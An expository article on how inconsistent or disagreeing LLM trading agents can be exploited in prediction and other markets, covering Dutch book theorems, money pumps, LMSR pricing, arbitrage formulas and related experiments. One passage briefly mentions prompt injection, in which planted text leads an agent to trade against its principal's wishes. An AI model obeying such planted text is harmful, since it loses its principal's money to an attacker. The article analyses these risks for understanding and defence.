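# Exploitation of inconsistent AI agents in markets and multi-agent trading

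## How AI agents trade and what it means to exploit them

An AI agent in a market is a program, today usually running on a large language model (LLM), that quotes prices, bargains or places orders for someone else. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) define such agents as autonomous software that pursues goals "on behalf of human principals". The principal is the person or firm whose money the agent trades and who bears the gains and losses. Exploiting an agent means profiting from predictable faults in its trades. Whether anyone can do this depends partly on old results about bets and probabilities. It also depends on facts about LLMs that researchers have only begun to measure, such as how much two models' prices differ and how often many agents make the same mistake.

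*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes LLM agents as the third wave of market automation, after electronic order matching and high-frequency trading. In September 2026, the American retail brokerage Robinhood offered trading agents to millions of customers, who can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). By default, the customer must approve each order. Customers can turn this step off, and Robinhood's terms leave all the risk with them, according to *Robinhood bringt KI-Agenten ins Depot* (Hammer, 2026).

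The investing app Public turns a customer's request into fixed rules, and once the customer approves them, its agent trades only within those rules (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). A mistake in the rules will repeat until the customer changes them, whereas a Robinhood agent with the approval step turned off can make a new mistake on every order. Professional traders expect less of the technology, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*).

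Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) contains a simple example of two agents pricing the same item differently. The company recruited 69 of its employees, gave each a budget of $100 and let agents running on its Claude models trade the employees' belongings in four parallel copies of the same market. In one copy, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, then Anthropic's smallest model, sold an employee's broken folding bike for $38. In another, an agent running on the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 sold it to the same buyer for $65.

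Anyone able to buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one would have made $27, but nobody could, because the two sales took place in separate copies of the market and no goods could pass between them. Financial contracts avoid this obstacle because their units are interchangeable and change hands in seconds. Suppose two people's agents trade a contract that pays $1 if the US Federal Reserve cuts interest rates at its next meeting. One agent offers to sell at 55 cents and the other offers to buy at 62. A trader who can reach both can act as an intermediary, buying from the first, selling to the second and keeping 7 cents whatever the Federal Reserve does.

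### How a probability becomes a price

Contracts of this kind trade in large numbers on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. KSL's *Inside the booming market for US midterm election bets* explains that people there buy and sell "yes" and "no" on questions such as which party will control Congress. If an agent puts the probability of "yes" at 0.60, it expects a contract that pays $1 on "yes" and nothing otherwise to pay 60 cents on average. If it cares only about average winnings, it will buy below 60 cents and sell above it. Philosophers have long used such bets to assign numbers to beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* calls the price of such a bet divided by its stake the "betting quotient", and the classical argument assumes that a person will take either side of the bet at that price.

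Real traders seldom buy and sell at the same price. They quote a bid, the price at which they will buy, and a higher ask, the price at which they will sell. In the classical dealer models that Aldridge surveys, the gap between the two, called the spread, compensates the trader for the risk of dealing with someone better informed. The spread also protects agents that disagree slightly. Suppose one agent puts an event's probability at 0.58, another puts it at 0.61, and each quotes 2 cents either side. The lowest ask is 60 cents and the highest bid is 59, so an intermediary who traded with both would lose a cent.

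Most electronic exchanges keep an order book, a list of all standing bids and asks. The exchange matches each incoming order with the best-priced standing order on the other side, or the earliest of these if several have the same price. If the 55-cent offer and the 62-cent bid in the example were on the same order book, the two agents would trade with each other. An intermediary's opportunity to profit lasts only where the agents cannot reach each other's quotes, for instance when they use different platforms or negotiate privately.

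A market can also do without an order book. The logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which the economist Robin Hanson devised, is an automated market maker: a formula that always quotes a price and raises it as traders buy. Its cost function is

C(q) = b log Σ exp(qᵢ/b)

where qᵢ is the number of shares of outcome i that the market maker has sold, the sum runs over all outcomes, and the logarithm is natural. A trader pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The current price of outcome i is exp(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of the same term over all outcomes, so the prices always add up to $1.

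The number b sets the depth of the market, meaning how many shares it takes to move the price. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) uses b = 100 in its experiments. A new market on a yes/no question opens at 50 cents, and with b = 100, ten "yes" shares cost $5.12 in total and lift the price to about 52.5 cents. With b = 1,000, the same ten shares would lift it only to about 50.25. Moving a price costs more as it gets closer to certainty. At b = 100, it costs about $22 to move "yes" from 50 to 60 cents, $69 to move it from 80 to 90 and $230 to move it from 90 to 99. Moving a price back is cheaper because the trader buys the unpopular side. A crowd of agents that drives "yes" from 50 cents to 90 spends $161, while a sceptic who buys "no" until "yes" is back at 50 spends $59.

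In a market that uses the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), the market maker can lose up to b log 2 on a yes/no question, where b is the liquidity parameter, or about $69 at b = 100. A trader's profit may come from that loss, so an experimenter has to check the agents' own accounts before attributing the profit to their faults.

The last price concept is fundamental value, which is what an asset is worth based on its payoffs. An experimenter who writes the rule for the payoffs can calculate this value and measure mispricing at every moment. Nobody knows the fundamental value of a contract on a real event. A contract at 70 cents that pays nothing may still have been priced correctly, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen 30% of the time. Only the results of many such contracts can show that 70 cents was too much.

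### Exploitation and ordinary gains from trade

Most trade exploits nobody. If the owner of a bike would have taken anything above $30 and the buyer would have paid anything up to $80 (invented figures), a sale at either $38 or $65 leaves them both better off than no sale. The price only determines how they divide the gain. Anthropic found that the model behind an agent affects this division. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average as seller than a Haiku agent did, and paid $2.45 less as buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The participants did not notice. They rated the fairness of Opus agents' deals 4.05 and Haiku agents' deals 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7. A principal whose agent bargains poorly loses part of the gain, but the trade still leaves both sides better off.

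Agents sometimes trade against their principal's interest. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) mentions overspending and unreasonable transactions in its review of earlier work on negotiation between shopping agents. In *Project Deal*, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Even this was a mistake rather than exploitation, because no seller had predicted it and sought out the agent that would make it. An agent can be exploited only if its fault is predictable enough for someone to trade on it.

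Exploitation is harder to distinguish from ordinary trading in event contracts, because one side's monetary gain is always the other's loss. Some of these trades still benefit both sides. UA.News' *Institutional trading volumes on prediction market platform Kalshi rose 4,124%* mentions a recycling firm that used contracts on a US price index to protect itself against swings in the price of cardboard. Such a firm may knowingly pay more than the contract's average payoff, as people do for insurance, in which case the seller isn't exploiting a mistake. The same article cites the economist Eric Zitzewitz, who distinguishes market makers from institutions that profit from retail traders' mistakes, such as overrating unlikely outcomes. A workable test is whether the profit would remain if the other side corrected its mistake. A market maker would still earn its spread, but a trader who sells overpriced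 long shots would lose that source of profit.

A third party can create a fault in an agent rather than wait for one to appear. Anthropic warns of prompt injection, in which someone plants text that causes an agent to act against its principal's wishes. The attacker's profit still comes from trades that the principal would have refused.

### Three faults

The faults that a third party can trade on differ in where the error lies and in how much risk the profit carries.

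- Inconsistent quotes come from a single agent, when no one assignment of probabilities could justify its prices. An agent that pays 60 cents for "the Federal Reserve cuts" and 50 cents for "it does not" has paid $1.10 for a pair that always pays $1.
- Disagreement lies between agents, each of which may be perfectly consistent on its own. The agents at 55 and 62 cents are an example.
- Shared error is a mistake that several agents make in the same direction at the same time. A hundred agents that all pay 70 cents for a contract worth 50 agree completely, and they are all wrong.

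Inconsistent quotes expose an agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the other side a profit. Disagreement between two traders can also give an intermediary a riskless profit, even if neither trader knows anything about interest rates. A shared error doesn't guarantee a profit. Someone who sells to the hundred agents at 70 cents makes 20 cents a contract on average if 50 cents is the correct estimate, but loses 30 cents on each one if the event happens. The seller therefore needs some reason to believe that 50 cents is the better estimate.

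Disagreement about probabilities also differs from disagreement about what a thing is worth to its owner, since two people can value a bicycle differently without either being wrong. If two agents with the same information assign probabilities of 0.52 and 0.65 to the same event, at least one of them is wrong. If they trade on the difference, each expects a gain that only one of them will get.

### What agents can share

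Whether a group of agents tends to disagree or to make the same errors should depend on what the agents have in common. Agents share a model when they run on the same trained weights. They share a developer when one company made their models, which may then have training data and methods in common even if the weights differ. They share a deployment environment when they work with the same prompts, news, tools or platform. For example, Hammer reports that Robinhood sells its customers add-on data feeds from Nasdaq and Unusual Whales. Agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models may therefore read the same data at the same moment. Hammer also reports that Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England warned that autonomous systems that react alike to the same signals could amplify price swings in times of stress.

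A common principal is something else, though it is easily mistaken for one of these. It means that the same person or firm owns the money behind several agents. The four conditions combine freely:

| Two agents | Same model | Same developer | Same environment | Same principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of two Robinhood customers who pick the same model | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Of two Robinhood customers, one on OpenAI, one on Anthropic | no | no | yes | no |
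| An Opus seller and a Haiku buyer in *Project Deal* | no | yes | yes | no |
| Of one fund that runs different developers' models on two exchanges | no | no | no | yes |

The principal matters because it determines who loses the money the intermediary gains. When the agents at 55 and 62 cents belong to different people, each person holds a position that looks good by their own agent's estimate, but together they have lost the 7 cents they could have split by trading directly. When both agents belong to one fund, the fund has bought a contract at 62 cents and sold the same contract at 55, so it has lost 7 cents for certain, as if a single agent had quoted inconsistently. Unlike two strangers, the fund can prevent this by comparing its agents' orders before submitting them.

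A shared model, by contrast, affects the prices themselves. Begin and colleagues had four small open-weight models make yes-or-no judgements and measured the error correlation, which is 0 when two agents' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. It averaged 0.68 for agents on the same model and 0.40 for agents on different models. Different models therefore still made many of the same mistakes, and copies of the same model sometimes disagreed. The researchers acknowledge that both figures may have been raised by the choice of questions, which came from a benchmark of popular misconceptions.

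Agents with different principals may trade more alike than one would expect. In *Project Deal*, an instruction to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave it. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which agents traded books on behalf of employees, reran its markets dozens of times and again found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Both experiments used only Claude models and involved haggling over goods, so they are weak evidence about how agents would price a contract on interest rates.

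### Kinds of evidence

Some consequences of these faults can be proved. The Dutch book theorem holds for any agent, human or machine, that meets its assumptions, but it does not establish whether a given agent meets them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an agent free to refuse a bet can avoid the guaranteed loss.

Tests of quoted prices use actual models. A researcher asks a model for the probabilities of related events and checks whether they are consistent, or asks several models the same question and compares their answers. These tests are inexpensive and can cover thousands of questions. They can show that the answers are faulty, but not whether an agent would have traded at those prices or how much it would have traded.

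In simulated markets the agents do trade, and the experimenter controls which agents share a model, knows the fundamental value and can add an exploiter. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), for example, is an open-source environment for studying markets in which AI agents search and buy for their users. But the experimenter also writes the trading rules and sets the budgets, and a profit that depends on those choices may not exist in other markets. *Project Deal* falls between a simulation and a real market. It used real goods and real money, but the participants were colleagues and no one was trying to cheat.

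Real markets involve real money and adversaries, but their price and volume records do not show which orders came from an LLM, let alone which model or prompt produced them. According to UA.News, public data do not show who made which trade on Kalshi, even for large institutions. The number of active agents is also uncertain. Robinhood has about 28 million customers. By Hammer's account, only 150,000 of them had used its connection for outside AI assistants, which opened in May 2026, before the company introduced its own agents.

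## Theory: sure profit from one inconsistent agent

A third party can profit from inconsistent quotes without knowing anything about the events it bets on. The agent in the earlier example pays 60 cents for "the Federal Reserve cuts" (event A) and 50 cents for "it does not". The third party, whom philosophers usually call the bookmaker, sells the agent both contracts and keeps 10 cents whether or not A happens.

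### The Dutch book theorem and its converse

The Dutch book theorem generalises this example. It applies to an agent that will buy or sell a $1 contract on each event at a single price. The agent's prices obey the axioms of probability if

- no price is negative;
- a contract on something that must be true costs $1;
- for two events that cannot both happen, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their separate prices.

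If the prices break any of these rules, some set of bets at those prices guarantees one side a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to construct such bets for each rule. If the agent sells a $1 contract on something certain to be true for 95 cents, the third party buys it and collects $1. For the addition rule, suppose the agent prices a quarter-point interest rate cut at 30 cents, a half-point cut at 10 cents and "one or the other" at 50 cents. The third party buys the two separate contracts for 40 cents and sells the combined one for 50. If either cut happens, one of the contracts it bought pays the $1 it owes on the combined contract, and if neither happens, it owes nothing, so it keeps 10 cents in every case.

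The theorem also extends to conditional bets, as Alan Hájek's survey, also titled *Dutch Book Arguments*, explains. These are bets that both sides call off, with a refund, if some condition fails. Suppose an agent prices "inflation does not fall" at 50 cents and "inflation falls and the Federal Reserve cuts" at 20 cents. A bet on a cut, conditional on inflation falling, should then cost 20/50, or 40 cents. If the agent prices it at 60, a third party can sell it ten conditional bets, buy ten contracts on "inflation falls and the Federal Reserve cuts" and buy six on "inflation does not fall". The third party makes exactly $1 in each case:

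| | Conditional bets | "Falls and cuts" | "Does not fall" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation falls, rate cut | −$4 | +$8 | −$3 | +$1 |
| Inflation falls, no cut | +$6 | −$2 | −$3 | +$1 |
| Inflation does not fall | $0 | −$2 | +$3 | +$1 |

This profit is harder to spot than the one on A and "not A", since no two of the agent's three prices conflict.

John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem in 1955. If an agent's prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss. Without the converse, the original theorem would give no reason to be consistent, because consistent agents might be just as vulnerable.

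The converse does not rule out losses that depend on what happens. An agent that prices A at 90 cents and "not A" at 10 is consistent. But if A's chance is 50%, the agent loses 40 cents on average each time it buys A at that price, four times the sure loss in the opening example. Hájek similarly notes that a certain loss of a penny is better than a 99.9% chance of losing a million dollars.

### The money pump

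Preferences can be inconsistent too. Suppose an agent compares laptops two at a time on price, speed and battery, and prefers the one that is better on at least two of the three. Laptop A is the cheapest and second fastest, with the worst battery. Laptop B is the second cheapest and the slowest, with the best battery. Laptop C is the most expensive and the fastest, with the second-best battery. The agent then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

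Exploiting such a circle is known as a money pump. In the version presented in *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022), the agent starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B and then pays a small sum to get A back. A third party can also charge for every swap. If the agent will pay $1 each time, it ends the round with its original laptop and $3 less, so a budget of $100 lasts 33 rounds. An agent that gave each laptop a single dollar value and always chose the one with the higher value would be safe, because its preferences could not form a circle.

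An agent that knows the whole sequence of offers in advance can work out what it would accept at the last one, reason backwards to see where the first swap leads, and refuse it. *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a different pump that works even on such an agent if the exploiter is persistent. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* weakens the assumptions, requiring only that the agent stay rational, and expect to stay rational, at points that rational choices could reach. Foresight is therefore not a complete defence, though the exploiter has to design the offers more carefully.

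### From inconsistency to loss

The argument from inconsistent prices to an actual loss needs several premises about how the agent trades:

1. It trades at its stated probability, with no margin.
2. It will take either side of the bet.
3. It will trade at any stake.
4. It judges each trade without remembering earlier ones.

A real trading agent can fail every one of these.

**Trading at the stated probability.** An agent that quotes a spread trades with a margin on each side. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, allow for this by treating buying and selling prices as separate quotes. The simplest inconsistency is then a bid above the agent's own ask for the same contract. For the agent that puts A at 60 cents and "not A" at 50, the third party's profit depends on the margin that the agent subtracts from each price when it buys:

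| Margin | Bid for A | Bid for "not A" | Total | Third party's profit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | 60 | 50 | $1.10 | 10 cents |
| 2 cents | 58 | 48 | $1.06 | 6 cents |
| 5 cents | 55 | 45 | $1.00 | none |
| 6 cents | 54 | 44 | $0.98 | a loss of 2 cents |

In general, if exactly one of n outcomes must happen and the agent's prices for them add up to $1 plus an excess e, a margin of e/n on each price removes the sure profit. An agent whose prices for five election candidates add up to $1.10 needs a margin of 2 cents. Trading fees help in the same way, since the third party pays them on every contract. But a margin does not correct the underlying estimates. If A's true chance is 40%, someone who sells A to the agent at 55 cents still makes 15 cents on average, but takes some risk.

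**Taking either side.** This premise is stronger than any single Dutch book requires. The agent only has to buy when its prices for A and "not A" add up to more than $1, and only has to sell when they add up to less. So an agent that is allowed to buy but not sell can't be exploited this way when its prices add up to less than $1. An agent can also have a legitimate reason to quote different prices for buying and selling, because a seller receives money now and may pay later, while a buyer pays now and may receive later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this point to Darrell Rowbottom.

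**Trading at any stake.** An agent's budget limits its losses. With $100, the agent can buy 90 pairs at $1.10 each, and it loses $9 when they settle. If it keeps reinvesting everything, it loses one eleventh of its money each round and has about $39 left after ten rounds (ignoring the need to buy whole contracts). If the contracts take a month to settle, this takes ten months, which gives the principal plenty of time to notice. Many agents also lower their bids as their holdings grow. If both bids fall by a cent after every 100 pairs, the third party makes 10 cents a pair on the first 100, 8 cents on the next 100 and so on, and stops after 500 pairs with a total profit of $30.

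**Forgetting earlier trades.** This premise assumes what Hájek calls the package principle, that the value of a collection of bets is the sum of the values of the individual bets. People often have good reason to violate it. In the encyclopedia's example, a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but refuse to take both. A trading agent that checks each order against its transaction log can also violate the principle to avoid a loss. If it has bought A at 60 cents, it can refuse to buy "not A" at 50 cents, because the pair would cost $1.10 and pay $1. The third party then holds only a bet against A, which may lose money.

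A log only helps if the agent consults it, which may matter especially for LLMs. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues on philosophical grounds that a model answering separate prompts will inevitably be vulnerable to Dutch books and money pumps, because choosing the most likely text is different from estimating a probability. In one of his examples, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B", which is consistent if A and B cannot both happen. But if the model always outputs its most likely answer, it will deny A, deny B and affirm "A or B". Goldstein accepts that the problem may disappear when the model answers everything in one continuous conversation, because it can then read its earlier answers.

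His conclusion is about the model's outputs, but a trading agent usually has ordinary software between the model and the market. That software can scale the two prices to sum to 100, which turns 60 and 50 into about 54.5 and 45.5, or reject any order that would lock in a loss. Such checks are easy for A and "not A" but get harder as the number of logically related contracts grows. They also can't cover trades by the principal's other agents if those agents keep separate logs. How inconsistent models' quotes are is an empirical question.

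### Who chooses the bets

Hájek's objection applies even to an agent that meets every premise. Any set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss guarantees it a gain if the two sides swap places. If somebody buys a bet on A from the agent for 60 cents and a bet on "not A" for 50, the agent receives $1.10 and pays out $1. Inconsistent quotes therefore also expose the agent's trading partners to sure losses. The mirror-image argument concludes that one ought to violate the axioms, and Hájek calls it the "Czech Book Argument".

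His own repair changes the premise so that the agent accepts favourable bets as well as fair ones. A consistent agent will then also take a sure gain when someone offers it. For example, an agent that values a bet on A at 55 cents and a bet on "not A" at 45 cents would sell the pair for $1.10. Inconsistency then gives an agent no extra opportunity for a sure gain, but still exposes it to a sure loss.

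In a market, the agent posts prices and a third party decides which to trade on and in which direction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, when both sides are trying to win, an inconsistent agent can gain for sure only through the other side's mistake. Careless customers might make such mistakes, and an agent that dealt only with them could come out ahead. But one attentive third party can trade against the same bad prices repeatedly, while a careless customer has no reason to keep choosing the losing side.

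### Measuring inconsistency as a rate of loss

The theorem classifies prices only as consistent or inconsistent, so it doesn't distinguish an agent whose prices are off by a tenth of a cent from one whose prices are off by 10 cents. The size of the sure loss doesn't distinguish them either, because the third party can double the loss by doubling the bets. In *Two Measures of Incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998) proposed measuring inconsistency by dividing the sure loss by the money that the bets require, and named arbitrage as a possible application.

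The rate of sure profit depends on what the profit is divided by. In the opening example, the agent could lose at most 60 cents on A and 50 cents on "not A", taking each bet separately, so it would have to set aside $1.10 to cover them. Its sure loss of 10 cents is 9.1% of that. The third party could lose at most 40 cents on the first bet and 50 on the second, so its profit is 11.1% of the 90 cents it sets aside. The paper also defines a neutral version, which divides by the number of $1 contracts and here gives 5 cents per contract. The third party maximizes each of these rates by selling equal numbers of the two contracts, as in this example. Unequal numbers can still guarantee some profit, which matters when an order is only partly filled. Against 100 contracts on A, the third party can sell any number between 80 and 120 on "not A".

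The percentage versions can give the same result for a small overpayment and a large one. If an agent pays $1.01 for a contract that is certain to pay $1, it is certain to lose one cent, which is also the most it can lose, so its rate of loss is 100%. The rate would be the same if it had paid $1.50. The neutral version gives 1 cent and 50 cents, which better fits the intuition that the second price is worse.

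Schervish and colleagues also apply the measure to the common practice of testing a hypothesis at the 5% level however noisy the measurements are. For measurements with standard deviations of 1 and 2, they show how to trade on the statistician's preferences between tests and guarantee a loss of up to 8.3% of the money the statistician would have to set aside. By the same measure, the agent that pays 60 and 50 cents is only slightly more inconsistent than this statistician.

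### Exploiting a reasoner with limited computing power

Some inconsistencies are unavoidable, because an agent would have to know every logical truth to be safe from every Dutch book. For example, mathematics determines whether a contract that pays $1 if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 will pay out, so a fully consistent agent must price it at either $1 or nothing. An agent that has not computed the digit might reasonably quote 10 cents, but anyone who has computed it can then make a sure profit.

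*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offers a weaker standard that a reasoner can meet. In its setup, a market lists prices for mathematical statements every day and must buy and sell at those prices, while a separate process gradually publishes proofs. On each day, a trader's holdings have a range of plausible values, one for each way of assigning truth and falsehood to the statements that fits the proofs published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above, meaning that there is a limit to its possible losses but not to its possible gains.

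Their simplest example is a market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader has never had more than $5 at risk. From then on, every share it buys is immediately worth $1, so its profit grows by 50 cents a day. The trader doesn't need a proof of the statements it buys. Suppose it buys ten shares of one statement at 20 cents each and ten of another at 30 cents, and a proof then shows that at least one of the two is true. The shares cost $5 and are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever proves which statement is true.

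A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if its computing time on day n grows at most as fast as some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can generate such prices. Roughly, it combines the possible traders into one large trader, considering more of them each day, and looks for prices at which that trader would make no trades. The prices can be inconsistent on any given day, but they must eventually settle, because if a price kept swinging between, say, 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever. In the limit, the prices obey the axioms of probability.

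This suits limited reasoners because they must correct any mistake that an efficient trader could profit from indefinitely, but not mistakes that nobody could find in a reasonable time. It does not show how far a reasoner's prices are from consistency on a particular day. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, propose using their rates of loss as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics, which would measure that distance.

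The criterion's weakness for an agent with real money is that it allows any finite loss. An agent with a budget of $100 could lose all of it before its prices improved, and this would not count as exploitation under the criterion, because the trader's $100 gain is bounded. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, as its designers acknowledge, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run.

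## Theory: profit from agents that disagree

A third party can make a sure profit from two agents that disagree, even if each satisfies the axioms of probability. Suppose agent X puts the chance of an interest rate cut at 0.60 and agent Y puts it at 0.45. Nobody can make a Dutch book against either agent alone, provided its other prices are consistent with its estimate. But an intermediary can buy a $1 contract on the cut from Y for 45 cents and sell the same contract to X for 60 cents, making 15 cents whether or not the cut happens.

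| | Agent X | Agent Y | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate cut | +40 cents | −55 cents | +15 cents |
| No rate cut | −60 cents | +45 cents | +15 cents |

The intermediary can make at most 15 cents, by paying Y 45 cents and charging X 60. At those prices both agents expect to break even, so they have no particular reason to trade. If the intermediary instead pays Y 47 cents and charges X 58, it keeps 11 cents, and each agent expects to gain 2.

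The true chance of a cut determines which agent pays for the intermediary's profit. At the prices in the table, X breaks even on average and Y loses the whole 15 cents if the chance is 60%, while Y breaks even and X loses the 15 cents if it is 45%. Both lose if the chance is between those values. At 52%, for example, X loses 8 cents on average and Y loses 7. Outside that range one agent gains, as at 70%, where X gains 10 cents and Y loses 25.

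If X and Y can trade directly, say at 52 cents, one of them will still lose money, but the other will receive it instead of an intermediary. Fees also reduce the intermediary's profit. A fee of 1 cent on each trade leaves the intermediary 13 cents, and a fee of 8 cents turns the profit into a loss of 1 cent. Wide enough spreads on the agents' own quotes also eliminate the profit.

Feinberg and Scarsini (2003), in *Rate of Arbitrage and Reconciled Beliefs*, give a formula for any number of agents and outcomes. They consider an outsider who only sells contracts, and they measure the profit per dollar that the outsider promises to pay. The highest rate that the outsider can guarantee is

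r = Σ maxᵢ pᵢ(ω) − 1

where pᵢ(ω) is the probability that agent i gives to outcome ω. In words, take the highest probability that any agent gives to each outcome, add these up and subtract 1. Here the outsider sells "cut" to X for 60 cents and "no cut" to Y for 55, receives $1.15 and owes exactly $1, so r is 15%.

On a yes/no question, r is the gap between the highest and lowest probability, and a third agent at 0.50 would not change it. On questions with more outcomes, extra agents can raise r. Suppose three agents each give a different election candidate a 50% chance and the other two candidates 25% each. An outsider who can reach only two of the agents can guarantee a profit of 25 cents per dollar. An outsider who can reach all three can sell each agent a bet that pays $1 if its favourite wins, for 50 cents each. The outsider collects $1.50 and owes $1 whoever wins, for a profit of 50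 cents. The formula assumes that the agents care only about average winnings and have no private information.

### When one principal owns both agents

A fund that owned both X and Y would bear the whole loss. Its simplest protection is internal netting, in which its software cancels X's buy order against Y's sell order before either reaches the market. The fund then holds no position and pays no fee, and the intermediary earns nothing.

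Netting favours the agent with the larger order, and order size may have nothing to do with accuracy. If X wants to buy 100 contracts and Y wants to sell 60, the remaining order for 40 contracts goes to market as a bet on X's estimate. The software also has to recognise contracts that are logically related. If one agent prices "the party wins the House" at 60 cents and another prices "the party wins the House and the Senate" at 70, an intermediary can buy the first contract, sell the second and keep at least 10 cents, even though the orders name different contracts.

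The fund could instead merge the estimates before trading. Feinberg and Scarsini propose a rule for a principal who has no opinion and relies on several advisers. The principal adopts the probabilities that minimise the best return an outsider could have expected from trading against the advisers' original estimates. Each outcome's probability is the highest that any adviser gave it, divided by 1 + r. For X and Y, the probability of a cut is 0.60/1.15, or about 52.2%. At that probability, the outsider's sale to X and its sale to Y each have an expected return of 15%. At the simple average, 52.5%, the sale to Y would have an expected return of 15.8%.

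The rule is unattractive as a forecasting method. On a yes/no question, its answer depends only on the two most extreme advisers, so ten more advisers at 0.60 would not change it. The rule also does not use the advisers' past accuracy. Feinberg and Scarsini acknowledge that it can even change a probability on which everyone agreed, and they present it as a plausible criterion rather than the correct one. How much a principal loses by combining several models' quotes has to be measured.

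### Whether a group can be irrational

Some philosophers have argued that disagreement makes a group irrational even when every member is consistent. They reason that if inconsistent prices make one person irrational because they guarantee a loss, then differing prices should make a group irrational for the same reason. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should we agree?*, credits the observation behind this argument to Ryder (1981) and Gillies (1991) and formulates a norm called "Consensus", which requires a single set of consistent probabilities to match every member's. People can violate this norm even when they assign probabilities to different events. If one person gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and another gives rain and wind tomorrow 0.8, no consistent set can contain both numbers.

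One reply is that a joint loss matters only to someone who bears it. When X and Y trade for two people with no connection to each other, neither person is certain to lose 15 cents, and X's principal has no reason to mind that Y sold cheaply to someone else. Gillies restricted the argument to groups with a shared purpose and good communication. Pettigrew restates these conditions as aiming at the greatest total benefit to the group's members and having some means of reaching agreement. A fund's trading agents plausibly form such a group, but randomly chosen customers of a broker do not.

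Another reason Pettigrew doubts the sure-loss argument is that it covers only one losing series of bets, and the same probabilities might gain enough on other bets to make up for the loss. He therefore considers all the choices the members might face, weighted by how likely each one is. Under certain assumptions about those likelihoods, a group that violates Consensus could always switch to probabilities that do better in total, however events turn out.

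Suppose, for example, that someone offers each agent one contract at a random price, with every price between $0 and $1 equally likely, and each agent buys if the price is below its probability. If X and Y both switched to a probability of 0.525, their combined winnings would rise by about 0.56 cents on average, whether or not the Federal Reserve cut rates. But judging by its original probability, each agent expects to lose 0.28 cents from the switch and the other to gain 0.84 cents. An agent that trades only for its own principal would refuse, so the improved argument still depends on someone caring about their combined winnings.

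Separate owners do have a selfish reason to care about an intermediary, though. If X and Y had traded directly at 52.5 cents, each would have got a price 7.5 cents better than through the intermediary. They would have needed to find each other, but not to agree on the probability.

A shared developer could make this easier by giving its models a common way to find and trade with one another, and it may also make price differences less frequent. But the customers' money stays separate. If X and Y run on one company's models but trade for different people, those people lose the 15 cents between them, and the company loses nothing directly.

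The developer also should not make its models agree by training them to ignore their own evidence. Pettigrew imagines a planner who can give two people, Ada and Baz, the same starting probabilities but cannot tell either what the other learns later. Ada will see the first of two fair coin tosses and Baz will see the second. If Ada sees heads and Baz sees tails, Ada will put the chance of two heads at 50% while Baz will know that it is zero. Pettigrew argues that they do better if they start from the same probabilities and each update on their own evidence than if they ignore what they see to avoid disagreeing. A developer whose models read different customers' documents is in much the same position as the planner.

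### Why rational agents may refuse to trade

Ada and Baz disagree because they have different evidence, and each one's price can reveal some of that evidence to the other. Suppose X and Y both initially put the chance of a cut at 0.50. X reads a central banker's speech and moves to 0.60, while Y reads a jobs report and moves to 0.45. If the speech and the report are independent evidence given the outcome, someone who started at 0.50 and read both would move to about 0.55. So if X and Y learn each other's probabilities and how the other reached them, both should move to about 0.55, and the intermediary's opportunity disappears.

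Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem applies to people with a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same evidence. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. The probabilities are common knowledge if everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

In 1982, Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey showed that new private information gives traders with a common prior no reason to trade with one another. The result assumes that they have already made every trade they wanted for other reasons, such as insurance, and that everyone's willingness to trade is common knowledge. Each trader can then infer from the other side's willingness that it has information that makes the deal less attractive.

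An intermediary can avoid this problem by keeping quotes private. Y sees an offer to buy at 47 cents and never learns that X would pay 58. A careful agent would still wonder why a stranger wants the contract, but the offer reveals much less than X's probability would.

The no-trade result also fails without a common prior. Feinberg and Scarsini trace the converse to work by Stephen Morris, Dov Samet and Yossi Feinberg between 1994 and 2000. With finitely many possible states of the world, agents' beliefs are compatible with a common prior exactly when no bet among them has two properties:

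- the agents' gains and losses always add up to zero;
- every agent expects to gain from its side of the bet, whatever it has observed.

If X and Y have different beliefs but no private information, each expects to gain 7.5 cents from a bet at 52.5 cents, and learning the other's price gives neither a reason to change its mind. An outsider can then take part of these expected gains.

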